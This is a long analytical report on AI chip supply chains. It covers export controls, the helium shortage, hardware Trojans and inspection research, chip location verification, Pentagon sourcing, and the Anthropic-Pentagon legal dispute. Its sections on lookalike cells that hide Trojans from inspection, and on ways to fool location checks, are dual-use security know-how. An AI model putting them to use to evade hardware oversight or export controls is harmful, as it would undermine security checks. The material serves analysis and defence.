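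The day before, China extended the pause by two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. On 24 November it did the same for the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

| Chinese control | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
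|---|---|---|
| Export licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods for the US military | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths, and for foreign-made goods with Chinese content | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

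The truce thus left the most damaging control in place. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that exporters still need a separate licence for each sale of the seven rare earths. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on exports to military users remains. Shortages have also continued. Fulco's *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit* describes disruption to Pentagon and commercial supply chains in October 2026, after another meeting between the two presidents failed to settle the matter.

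China's rare earth restrictions don't seem to have disrupted the supply of AI chips. Sales of AI computing power kept growing about 2.5 times a year throughout, and the limits on production in 2025 were packaging and memory. Chip factories need only small amounts of rare earths, and their suppliers may have had stocks. The continued growth is weaker evidence about the October rules, because China suspended them before they could affect anyone's supply of foreign-made parts.

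China did gain from the controls. In July 2025 Washington lifted recent restrictions on selling chip design software to China, as part of a deal under which Beijing would approve more rare earth exports. In November it announced a one-year suspension of a new rule extending its trade blacklist to subsidiaries at least half-owned by listed companies. But the threat of a supply cutoff did not stop the United States from imposing further chip restrictions in November 2026. China could have retaliated by letting the suspension of its gallium controls expire, but chose not to. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing still has a "re-escalation switch" if Washington goes further.

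### Nexperia and the carmakers

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes transistors, diodes and other simple chips, many of which sell for a few cents. At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions, because it feared that the chief executive was moving technology and production to China. A court in Amsterdam then suspended him. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips, including many cut from wafers made in Europe.

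Theo Smid, an economist at Atradius, recalls in GTR's *Highly concentrated trade flows pose growing risks to AI supply chain* that European carmakers came within weeks of stopping production. Honda had to stop a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. Other companies make similar parts, but carmakers kept few in stock and had to test any replacement before using it.

China began allowing exports for civilian use again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month. But the Dutch side of Nexperia had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the two sides of the company continued to fight over who was in charge. Neither government could run the whole production process, although each could stop half of it.

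### Helium and the Strait of Hormuz

Chip factories use helium to cool wafers, find leaks and carry other gases. It is a by-product of natural gas production, and Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply in 2025. On 2 March 2026 Iranian drones and missiles hit Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex. BISI's *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility* puts the immediate loss at 30 to 38% of world supply and reports that Qatar's state energy company expected full repairs to take three to five years. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar ships its helium.

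Asian chipmakers looked very exposed. South Korea bought 64.7% of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking*. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's imports of rare gases, including helium, at nearly 88%, up from 46% four years earlier. Helium is hard to stockpile. It travels as an extremely cold liquid that slowly warms and escapes, so suppliers usually have to deliver it within 45 days. Chipmakers can store about six weeks' worth. Around 200 of the special containers used to ship it were stuck near the strait.

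The shortage affected some of the chip industry's suppliers within weeks, but chip factories themselves carried on. *Helium Shipment Disruption Begins Impacting Chip Production* (Baptista, 2026) quotes a sales manager at VAT, a Swiss maker of components for the industry, who said that the shortage was already affecting production at VAT and elsewhere. In April, TSMC's finance chief said that the company had several suppliers and safety stocks and expected no near-term effect, according to AFP's *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026).

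*The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found still no measurable effect on chip production or sales by mid-May. Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, had predicted this in March, and chipmakers have reason to reassure their customers, but later evidence supports the finding. In November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported that a chemistry professor had heard of no company closing a plant. Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, had three helium suppliers, and only one was rationing deliveries. TSMC reported record profits in October.

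Recycling helium helped a great deal. TSMC recovers 80 to 90% of the helium it uses, so it buys only the remaining 10 to 20%. At 80% recovery, a tank that would otherwise last six weeks lasts thirty weeks. Raising the recovery rate from 80% to 90% halves the amount a factory has to buy.

Other producers filled part of the gap. By July the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Intel and Micron already got most of their helium from the United States. Chipmakers could also outbid many other users, since helium is a small part of a chip's cost. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by more than 30% on average from July (DIGITIMES, 2026, *China moves to build helium reserve*). GlobalFoundries expected the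 shortage to take only about half a percentage point off its profit margin each quarter.

World supply has stayed tight. Russia imposed temporary export controls in April to protect its own users, and China introduced a temporary export ban on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, interprets the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect the Middle East's supply problems to ease quickly. The US government might once have released helium from a national reserve in Texas, but St. John (2026) recounts in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* that it sold the system to the gas company Messer in 2024. In October 2026 the government added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal financing available to producers. The closure of the strait therefore affected helium for chipmaking mostly through its price and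 origin. A second large loss, for example in the United States, would be much harder to absorb while Qatar's plants are still under repair.

### Speed, substitutes and bargaining power

| What was cut off | How soon it did damage | What buyers could use instead | What the party responsible gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexperia's chips, 2025 | Within weeks | Similar parts from other makers, after testing | The Dutch suspended their order, but the dispute continued |
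| Seven rare earths, 2025 | One to two months | Very little from outside China | US concessions on chip software and, later, the blacklist |
| Gallium, germanium and antimony, 2024 | Slowly, with no large stoppages reported | Stocks, and supplies through other countries | Something to trade in the 2025 truce |
| Qatari helium, 2026 | Prices rose within weeks | Recycling, and helium from other countries | Nothing obvious from the chip industry |
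| Taiwan's chips (hypothetical) | Two or three months for shipments, five or six for working capacity | Some processors from Samsung and Intel, but hardly any packaging | Unknown |

Shortages of the cheapest parts did damage most quickly, because a car can't leave the factory without a part worth a few cents and carmakers had kept their stocks small to save money. Helium has almost no substitute in chipmaking, but a factory can use American helium exactly as it used Qatari helium. Processors from different foundries aren't interchangeable in this way. Smid expects a disruption to advanced AI hardware to take longer to appear than the Nexperia shortage did, but to be more severe and harder to work around.

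How much a government gains from cutting off a supply also depends on whether it can restore it. China can approve a licence in a day, which gives the other side a reason to make a deal, whereas nobody can offer to restore Ras Laffan that quickly. For the same reason, a blockade of Taiwan would give China more to bargain with than a war that wrecked the factories, at least while Taiwan had fuel and the machines still worked.

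Using a threat also encourages buyers to prepare for the next one. The United States has started a mineral stockpile, Project Vault, and signed supply deals with Australia, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, while Australia and Canada have put public money into reserves and processing. None of this will soon replace a supplier with 99% of the market. But stockpiles can lengthen the time before a shortage stops production, which was only about two months in the rare earth dispute.

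## Can chips be tampered with or used to spy on their owners?

Intelligence agencies have tampered with communications equipment before it reached customers, and laboratory researchers have built hidden malicious circuits. But there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone secretly altering an advanced processor at a foundry. This is weak reassurance, because the best published inspections cover chips much older and smaller than today's AI processors. Counterfeit parts are a far more common problem.

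Governments also disagree about openly adding features that help verify a chip's location. US lawmakers want them in exported AI chips, and China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether its chips can already be tracked or shut down remotely.

### Who has access to a chip

| Step | Who has access | What might reveal a change |
|---|---|---|
| Bought-in blocks of circuitry | The outside firms that designed them | A review of the design before manufacture |
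| Design | The designer's engineers, and the makers of their software | The same review |
| Foundry | Staff who handle the design files, masks and wafers | Comparing finished chips with the design |
| Packaging and testing | Staff at the packaging plant | Electrical tests and X-rays |
| Board assembly and shipping | Assemblers, carriers and anyone who can divert a parcel | Comparing the board with one known to be good |

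People at different steps could also work together. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), published in June by the US standards agency, NIST, gives a way to rank such combinations. It considers collusion among the designer, the integrator who combines the blocks of circuitry, and the manufacturer. For the threat of a hardware Trojan, all three together score 10 out of 10, the designer and integrator score 8, and the integrator and manufacturer score 6.

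The team ranks the designer as more dangerous because a designer knows which conditions almost never occur in testing and can make the Trojan wait for one of them. They argue that a manufacturer has to add circuitry that an inspector might notice. The scores are the team's judgments of relative severity and don't measure how likely an attack is. They also don't account for how many customers one culprit could reach. A corrupt engineer at Nvidia could alter Nvidia's chips, while one at TSMC might have access to the chips of all four main AI designers.

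### Comparing real chips with their designs

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) is the most realistic public test of inspection. It compared four real chips, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre generations, with their design files. The team couldn't alter finished chips, so Moos, who had designed them, altered the files instead. He made ten changes per chip at random places, either adding a standard cell (a small ready-made circuit that performs one logical operation) or replacing one cell with another. His colleagues then looked for the differences without knowing where they were.

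Researchers ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software matched the pictures to the design file and checked every cell.

| Result | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells checked | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
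| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the newest chip. False alarms affected about one cell in 6,600, and many came from dirt. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. A clean room and a better microscope would help.

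AI processors are much harder to inspect. The area photographed on the 28-nanometre chip was just under 1 square millimetre, while the processor in Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph it, and its finer features would probably require slower, sharper imaging. Using several microscopes would save time, but people would still have to check the false alarms. A processor with 100 million cells would produce about 25,000 false alarms at the rate found on the 28-nanometre chip.

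The inspection also destroys the chip, so only a sample can be checked. If someone altered the mask, checking one chip would be enough, because every chip printed from that mask would have the same change. But a sample would probably miss a few chips swapped in later.

Inspectors also need the original design file, and the method assumes that this file contains no Trojan. Nvidia could use the method to check TSMC's work, but a customer who doubts Nvidia could not use it to check Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia keeps its designs secret and a Trojan from its own engineers would appear in both the file and the chip.

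Random changes are probably easier to find than ones a clever attacker would choose. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same pictures with a better method that found every planted change and gave fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But they found pairs of cells that had different functions and looked the same to their software. There were five pairs at 28 nanometres, one each at 40 and 90, and none at 65. They used such cells to design a Trojan that the inspection would not have detected in a small open-source processor. An attacker who only swaps cells adds no circuitry, which weakens NIST's reason for ranking manufacturers below designers.

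More expensive imaging could tell some of these pairs apart. A cheaper defence is to identify the lookalike cells and leave them out of sensitive designs. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to carry very little penalty in chip area or speed.

### Searching a design before manufacture

Software can also look for Trojans in a chip's design before a foundry makes it. Published results on small circuits look excellent. *SALTY* (Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector on 16 public examples, where it flagged about 98% of the wires that belonged to Trojans and cleared about 98% of the others.

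In November 2025, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband tested three other leading detectors on much larger designs, the biggest with 1.78 million connection points (*Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*). They inserted harmless patterns that resemble Trojans into the designs. Like most detectors, these had been trained on small public examples.

One detector could not process the four largest designs, and on all the others except the smallest, it did no better than chance at finding the rarest signals. Another could process the large designs but became less sensitive as designs grew. The best was right 49% to 70% of the time and often highlighted part of the affected region without locating the exact trigger. In their abstract, Popryho and colleagues describe these results as a failure to detect Trojans, which slightly understates the performance of the best detector,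 which they developed themselves.

Accuracy is also a poor measure here. Trojans usually make up less than 0.1% of a design, so a program that labeled everything clean would be over 99.9% accurate while missing every Trojan. If SALTY did as well on the largest design as on its small circuits, it would still wrongly flag about 33,000 connection points. Detectors trained on large designs might do better, but the experiment didn't test that, and it used no manufactured chips.

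### Documented tampering and the Supermicro story

The best documented cases of tampering involve whole devices. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted parcels of network equipment, installed surveillance implants and sent the equipment on. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold governments encryption machines with deliberate weaknesses. In 2024, Israel hid explosives in pagers that Hezbollah then bought. In each case the attackers controlled a supplier or a delivery, which is much easier than secretly altering a processor inside someone else's foundry.

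In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had arranged for tiny chips to be added to server boards made for Supermicro, an American company. It cited 17 unnamed sources and reported that the servers had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's cybersecurity agency said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. An outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware on the boards it tested.

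Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer one in 2021, in which some former officials spoke by name about US investigations of Supermicro's products. Secrecy could explain why investigators released nothing, and researchers have since built similar implants to show that the method could work. But nobody has publicly produced an altered board, so the central claim remains unproven. Rekhi and colleagues cite a news article about the claim as their example of hardware that transmits secrets, but the citation adds no evidence.

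### Counterfeit parts

A counterfeit part may be an old chip taken from discarded equipment and relabeled, a chip that failed its tests, or a cheaper model sold as a better one. It may work at first but fail early, particularly in heat or vibration.

In 2012 a US Senate investigation reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronic parts in the defence supply chain over two years, involving more than a million parts. Investigators traced over 100 of the cases, and more than 70% led to China. Some suspect memory chips had ended up in cockpit displays for military transport aircraft. The same year, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, bought 16 parts from online sellers. None was genuine, and four had part numbers the auditors had made up.

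These figures are old and come from investigations that set out to find counterfeits, so they don't measure today's rate. But counterfeits have been documented on a far larger scale than hardware Trojans. The Pentagon is especially exposed because it keeps aircraft for decades, long after the original chipmakers have stopped making the parts, so it has to buy them from brokers.

Large AI developers mostly buy new chips directly from Nvidia or established server makers, so counterfeits are probably a smaller problem for them. The risk is higher for buyers who go through little-known resellers because of shortages or export controls. Ordinary precautions also work better against counterfeits than against Trojans. Buyers can require records tracing chips back to the manufacturer, X-ray a sample, and test whether a chip's performance matches its label.

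### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification usually works by measuring how long a chip takes to reply to a message. Many AI chips already contain a unique secret key that they use to prove their identity. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the server times the reply. A machine without the key cannot produce the signature, and a recording of an old reply won't match the new number.

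Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and has to go there and back, so:

greatest possible distance in km ≈ 100 × (reply time − chip's processing time), in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 3 milliseconds, excluding processing time, the chip is at most about 300 km away. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from China, which adds only 1.3 milliseconds to the reply time, and ordinary network delays can easily be longer than that.

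Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a rudimentary version has worked on the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own, due to appear first on its Blackwell chips. They estimate that the chip's built-in software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for Nvidia.

Location checks that time a chip's replies to trusted servers can be cheated. An owner can slow the replies, which hides where the chip is but can't make it look closer. If the system assumes normal network speeds, unusually direct fibre can make a chip look closer than it is, though only within the physical limit on signal speed. Someone who takes over a trusted server can falsify the measurements completely. The method also can't locate a chip stored in a crate or warehouse, because the chip has to be running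 and connected to reply.

Inspectors could visit data centres instead, but Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 US indictment that shows how a visit can go wrong. Prosecutors allege that men linked to Supermicro set up non-working copies of servers with the right labels and serial numbers after sending the real ones to China. (This case is unrelated to the 2018 story.)

Without any new software, an official could also ask the owner to send back randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. If 10% of an owner's chips had gone missing, 29 requests would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% had gone missing, it would take about 300 requests to have the same chance.

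### The US Chip Security Act

Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). It would have required chipmakers to build location verification into advanced AI chips before exporting them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a more flexible version in March 2026. Its main clause, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether an exported chip has been illegally diverted.

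The department could choose timed replies or periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, reasonably objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise ones, so an owner could prepare for them.

By July 2026, the bill and two others on chip exports were expected to go into the Senate's yearly defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. On 8 December the House's defence bill included all three, and Bloomberg reported that Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). They were not yet law. The House and Senate versions released that day still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). If the bill became law that month with the committee's deadline, the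 requirement could start as late as December 2027.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions. Foster has an interest in saying this, but the H100 prototype and Nvidia's development work support his claim.

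### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with less computing power than its best chips to comply with US export controls. Washington restricted the H20 too in April 2025, then said in July that it would allow sales again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "back-door" security risks in the H20 and hand over supporting documents. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in advanced chips, and said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

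Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would give anyone remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely.) He argued that hackers would eventually find any such mechanism. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s. Officials would have held spare keys to its encryption, and a researcher soon found a flaw in the chip. Reber did not object to optional software that customers control, and Nvidia later said customers could choose whether to install its own location service.

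The regulator published no technical evidence with its summons. The Chip Security Act can't be the reason for any secret feature in the H20, because Nvidia was selling the chip before anyone introduced the bill. Beijing also had a commercial motive, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy more chips from Chinese designers.

Nvidia has said that the H20 has no back door but has not proved it. Proving it would be difficult even if the company cooperated fully, because outsiders would have to examine the secret design, the built-in software and every later update, and then check that the finished chips matched. No published inspection method has been shown to work at close to the H20's scale.

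### Security feature or back door?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act have good evidence that timed replies can place a running chip within a region, and that the system would be cheap. They have not shown that it would stop much smuggling. A smuggler could keep the chip offline or block its replies. This would help officials investigate, because they would know which buyer's chips had stopped replying, but the chip would still work.

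A back door is normally a hidden way past the owner's controls. An openly documented feature that signs a random number doesn't fit that description, because it gives nobody access to the owner's data and can't switch anything off. The comparison with the Clipper chip is weaker than Reber suggests, because Clipper was designed to let officials decrypt people's conversations. Nobody seems to have demonstrated an attack through a location check on an AI chip.

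Owners still have reasons to worry. A chip's location is sensitive if the owner is an army or an intelligence agency. The check also depends on built-in software that the manufacturer can update, and a later update could add other functions. Manufacturers already have this power, but owners can often refuse an update or disconnect the machine, and a compulsory check might take away that choice. Because Nvidia dominates the market, one mistake in the software could affect most of the world's AI computing.

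The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. But the clause it quotes, which predates the March 2026 version, only prevents anyone from reading the bill as *requiring* features that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch. The clause does not stop a company from adding one or a later law from requiring one.

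That later demand is a realistic concern, because a location check without a penalty is easy to ignore. The obvious way to strengthen the check would be to make chips slow down or stop when they fail to respond, which would make Nvidia's and China's objections much harder to dismiss.

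## How far do governments and armed forces depend on commercial AI and chips?

Armed forces buy their most advanced chips and AI models from companies that earn nearly all their money from other customers. The Pentagon can't trace most of the suppliers behind its weapons, and no government appears to have built a frontier model of its own. The US government has legal power over American AI companies and used it twice against Anthropic in 2026, first to shut the company out of military work and then to restrict foreigners' access to its strongest models. Allied governments rely on the same companies but have no such power over them.

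### Where weapons parts come from

The Pentagon estimates that more than 200,000 suppliers help produce its weapons and other goods. In *Defense Industrial Base* (July 2025), federal auditors at GAO found that the government knows very little about where these goods and their parts come from.

Pentagon purchasing records name only one country of origin per purchase, the one that supplied most of the content, and don't cover the parts. They list the United States as the origin for about 96% of spending on goods from 2020 to 2024. They also list 114 of 115 contracts for the F-35 fighter jet as American, although some of the jets contained Chinese magnets.

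The records on chips are no better. The Pentagon bought $1.3 billion of microcircuits directly over those five years, nearly all of them listed as American-made. Yet its officials estimate that 88% of microelectronics production and 98% of assembly, packaging and testing take place overseas, mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and China. These percentages cover all microelectronics, not just the Pentagon's purchases. Nobody seems to know what share of the Pentagon's chips is foreign, because contractors buy most of the chips that go into weapons and usually don't have to report where they came from.

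The Pentagon has tried several ways to find out.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| A database of F-35 suppliers | Covers the nearest two levels of suppliers for 30,000 of 40,000 parts, but under 10% of all the suppliers behind those parts |
| A map of suppliers for 732 weapons and programmes | Mostly stops two levels below the main contractor; on hold in March 2025 |
| A survey of 63 suppliers | 37 agreed to take part, and five had given complete answers |
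| Commercial tracing software | 60 to 70% accurate in an Air Force assessment |

The map suggested that the MQ-9 Reaper drone's suppliers were mostly American, with some in Europe, but a closer study found Chinese suppliers further down the chain.

The Pentagon learned about the F-35 magnets only because the main contractor, Lockheed Martin, reported them. Officials decided the magnets were safe and issued waivers in 2023 and 2024 to accept the jets. But one official told the auditors that production had stopped for six months each time and that payments to Lockheed Martin had stopped too. Other suppliers could reasonably conclude that they are better off not looking for similar problems in their own parts.

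GAO recommended that the Pentagon set priorities and deadlines for sharing supplier data, put one organisation in charge of adopting commercial tracing methods, and test contracts that require suppliers to disclose countries of origin. The Pentagon agreed to all three. In January 2026 it expected to finish by June, but GAO still lists them as open.

### Trusted suppliers and small orders

The Pentagon generally has to use trusted suppliers for chips designed specially for the military. These are companies whose staff, premises and procedures a Pentagon agency has vetted. Over $400 million of the $1.3 billion went on one type of microcircuit from these suppliers, which made it in American factories using ordinary commercial processes.

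The rule doesn't cover standard commercial products, which include Nvidia processors even when an army buys them. The chips that run AI models therefore fall outside the main programme for securing military chips. The Pentagon couldn't easily add them to the programme, because its contract with GlobalFoundries covers only much older manufacturing processes.

The Pentagon buys far too few chips to support a leading-edge factory of its own. Its direct purchases averaged about $260 million a year, not counting the chips inside the equipment it buys. A new TSMC factory can cost up to $25 billion. At that price, recovering the cost over five years would take $5 billion a year, before paying for staff, power or materials. The Pentagon's direct purchases would cover about 5% of that. Even the roughly $7 billion that all the world's governments spent on chips in 2025 wouldn't support many factories,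 and much of it went on older types of chip.

Military orders are also small and varied. Suppose a missile programme needs 10,000 custom chips a year and each wafer yields 300 good ones. The programme needs 34 wafers, which a factory processing 20,000 wafers a month gets through in a little over an hour. If the masks for the design cost $20 million, they add $2,000 to the price of each of the first 10,000 chips. A phone maker that orders 10 million chips pays $2 each for its masks. (These numbers are illustrative, but masks for advanced chips do cost millions of dollars.)

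A factory that made only military chips would also learn more slowly from its faults, so its chips would probably be worse as well as more expensive.

The cheaper option is to pay for secure production inside a commercial factory. In 2024 the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion for this. But Intel has to stay competitive in the commercial market, or the Pentagon could lose access to new technology again, as it did with GlobalFoundries.

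### The ban on SMIC, CXMT and YMTC

Section 5949 of the US defence law for fiscal year 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies: the foundry SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban starts on 23 December 2027 and covers civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon. Officials can add other companies that they find to be owned by, controlled by or connected to the government of China or another country of concern. Until they do, agencies can buy products with chips from other Chinese manufacturers, such as the foundry Hua Hong.

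The FAR Council (2026), which writes federal purchasing rules, proposed early that year to bar agencies from buying any product or service that includes a banned chip. For critical systems, the rules would also bar products that use another product containing such a chip. For example, an agency might have to reject a ground control station that has no banned chips itself because the drone it controls contains a chip from SMIC.

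There is no exemption for small purchases, but there are several other ways around the ban:

- Agencies can keep equipment they bought before the start date, and can go on repairing it with banned chips.
- Commercial products and services with no alternative source are exempt until 23 December 2028.
- Officials can seek a waiver.

Sellers would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into their products, certify the result and pass the same rules on to their subcontractors. If they later found or suspected a banned chip, they would have to report it within 72 hours, although the law allows up to 60 days. In return, the law protects them from civil liability. A company that reports a chip in somebody else's product gets this protection automatically, while one that reports a chip in its own product must show that it tried to find and remove it. This protection partly solves the problem seen with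 the F-35, where disclosure was expensive.

Finding the chips will still be hard. SMIC makes chips for other companies, so a chip from its factories can carry an American or European brand. CXMT's memory can end up in another company's module, which can end up in a third company's computer. Some of the 18 respondents to an earlier notice warned that banned parts could enter at almost any stage of manufacturing. A seller that searches websites and questions its suppliers might still certify its product incorrectly, even in good faith.

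The main parts of the leading American AI systems should comply with the ban easily, since none of the three Chinese companies makes their processors or high-bandwidth memory. But a server rack holds thousands of other chips that are harder to trace, including cheap ones that control power and cooling. The memory shortage could make compliance harder by giving computer makers a reason to buy from CXMT just before the ban starts.

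The FAR Council justifies the ban mainly by citing the danger of tampering, but there is little public evidence of tampering with individual chips. The ban probably does more to protect the government against China withholding parts than against tampering, as long as agencies find other suppliers before the exceptions expire.

### How armed forces get AI models

Private laboratories built Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini for businesses and the public, then adapted them for government. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 they have had their own version, Claude Gov. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years to bring AI into the Pentagon's work. Google, OpenAI and xAI won similar agreements at about the same time.

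The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic's models reach military users. Anthropic first went through 18 months of vetting to get a top-secret clearance. It supplies a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the model before anyone uses it. After that, Anthropic cannot change the model, switch it off or see what users ask. An improved version counts as a new model and has to pass the tests again.

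The armed forces therefore depend on an AI laboratory much as a data centre depends on a chipmaker. If the relationship broke down, the model they already have would keep working but would fall behind newer ones.

Anthropic has three ways to limit what customers do with the ordinary commercial version of Claude. It trains the model to refuse some requests, runs software that can detect and block harmful use, and has customers agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the monitoring software can only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and the usage policy is a contract that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

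### From contract talks to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets without a person's decision. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

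Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would name it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Claude as either a danger to the armed forces or essential to them.

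Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written in a memo that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat to national security, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, but Anthropic sued five days later.

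### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended one designation on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, records that the appeals judges did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during a war for the sake of one company's finances.

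Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| The law | A 2010 law on the Pentagon's national security systems | A 2018 law on information technology across federal agencies |
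| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | It has no access to the model once the Pentagon is using it | It builds restrictions into the model, and these had already blocked some government tasks |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to respond |
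| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The rulings conflict partly because one law refers to "an adversary" and the 2018 law refers to "any person", so a company doesn't have to be hostile to fall under the 2018 law. Both laws are about sabotage and similar interference with computer systems. The judges also interpreted the same events differently. Lin thought the government's public statements showed that it wanted to make an example of Anthropic, while the majority in Washington accepted that the dispute was about the contract.

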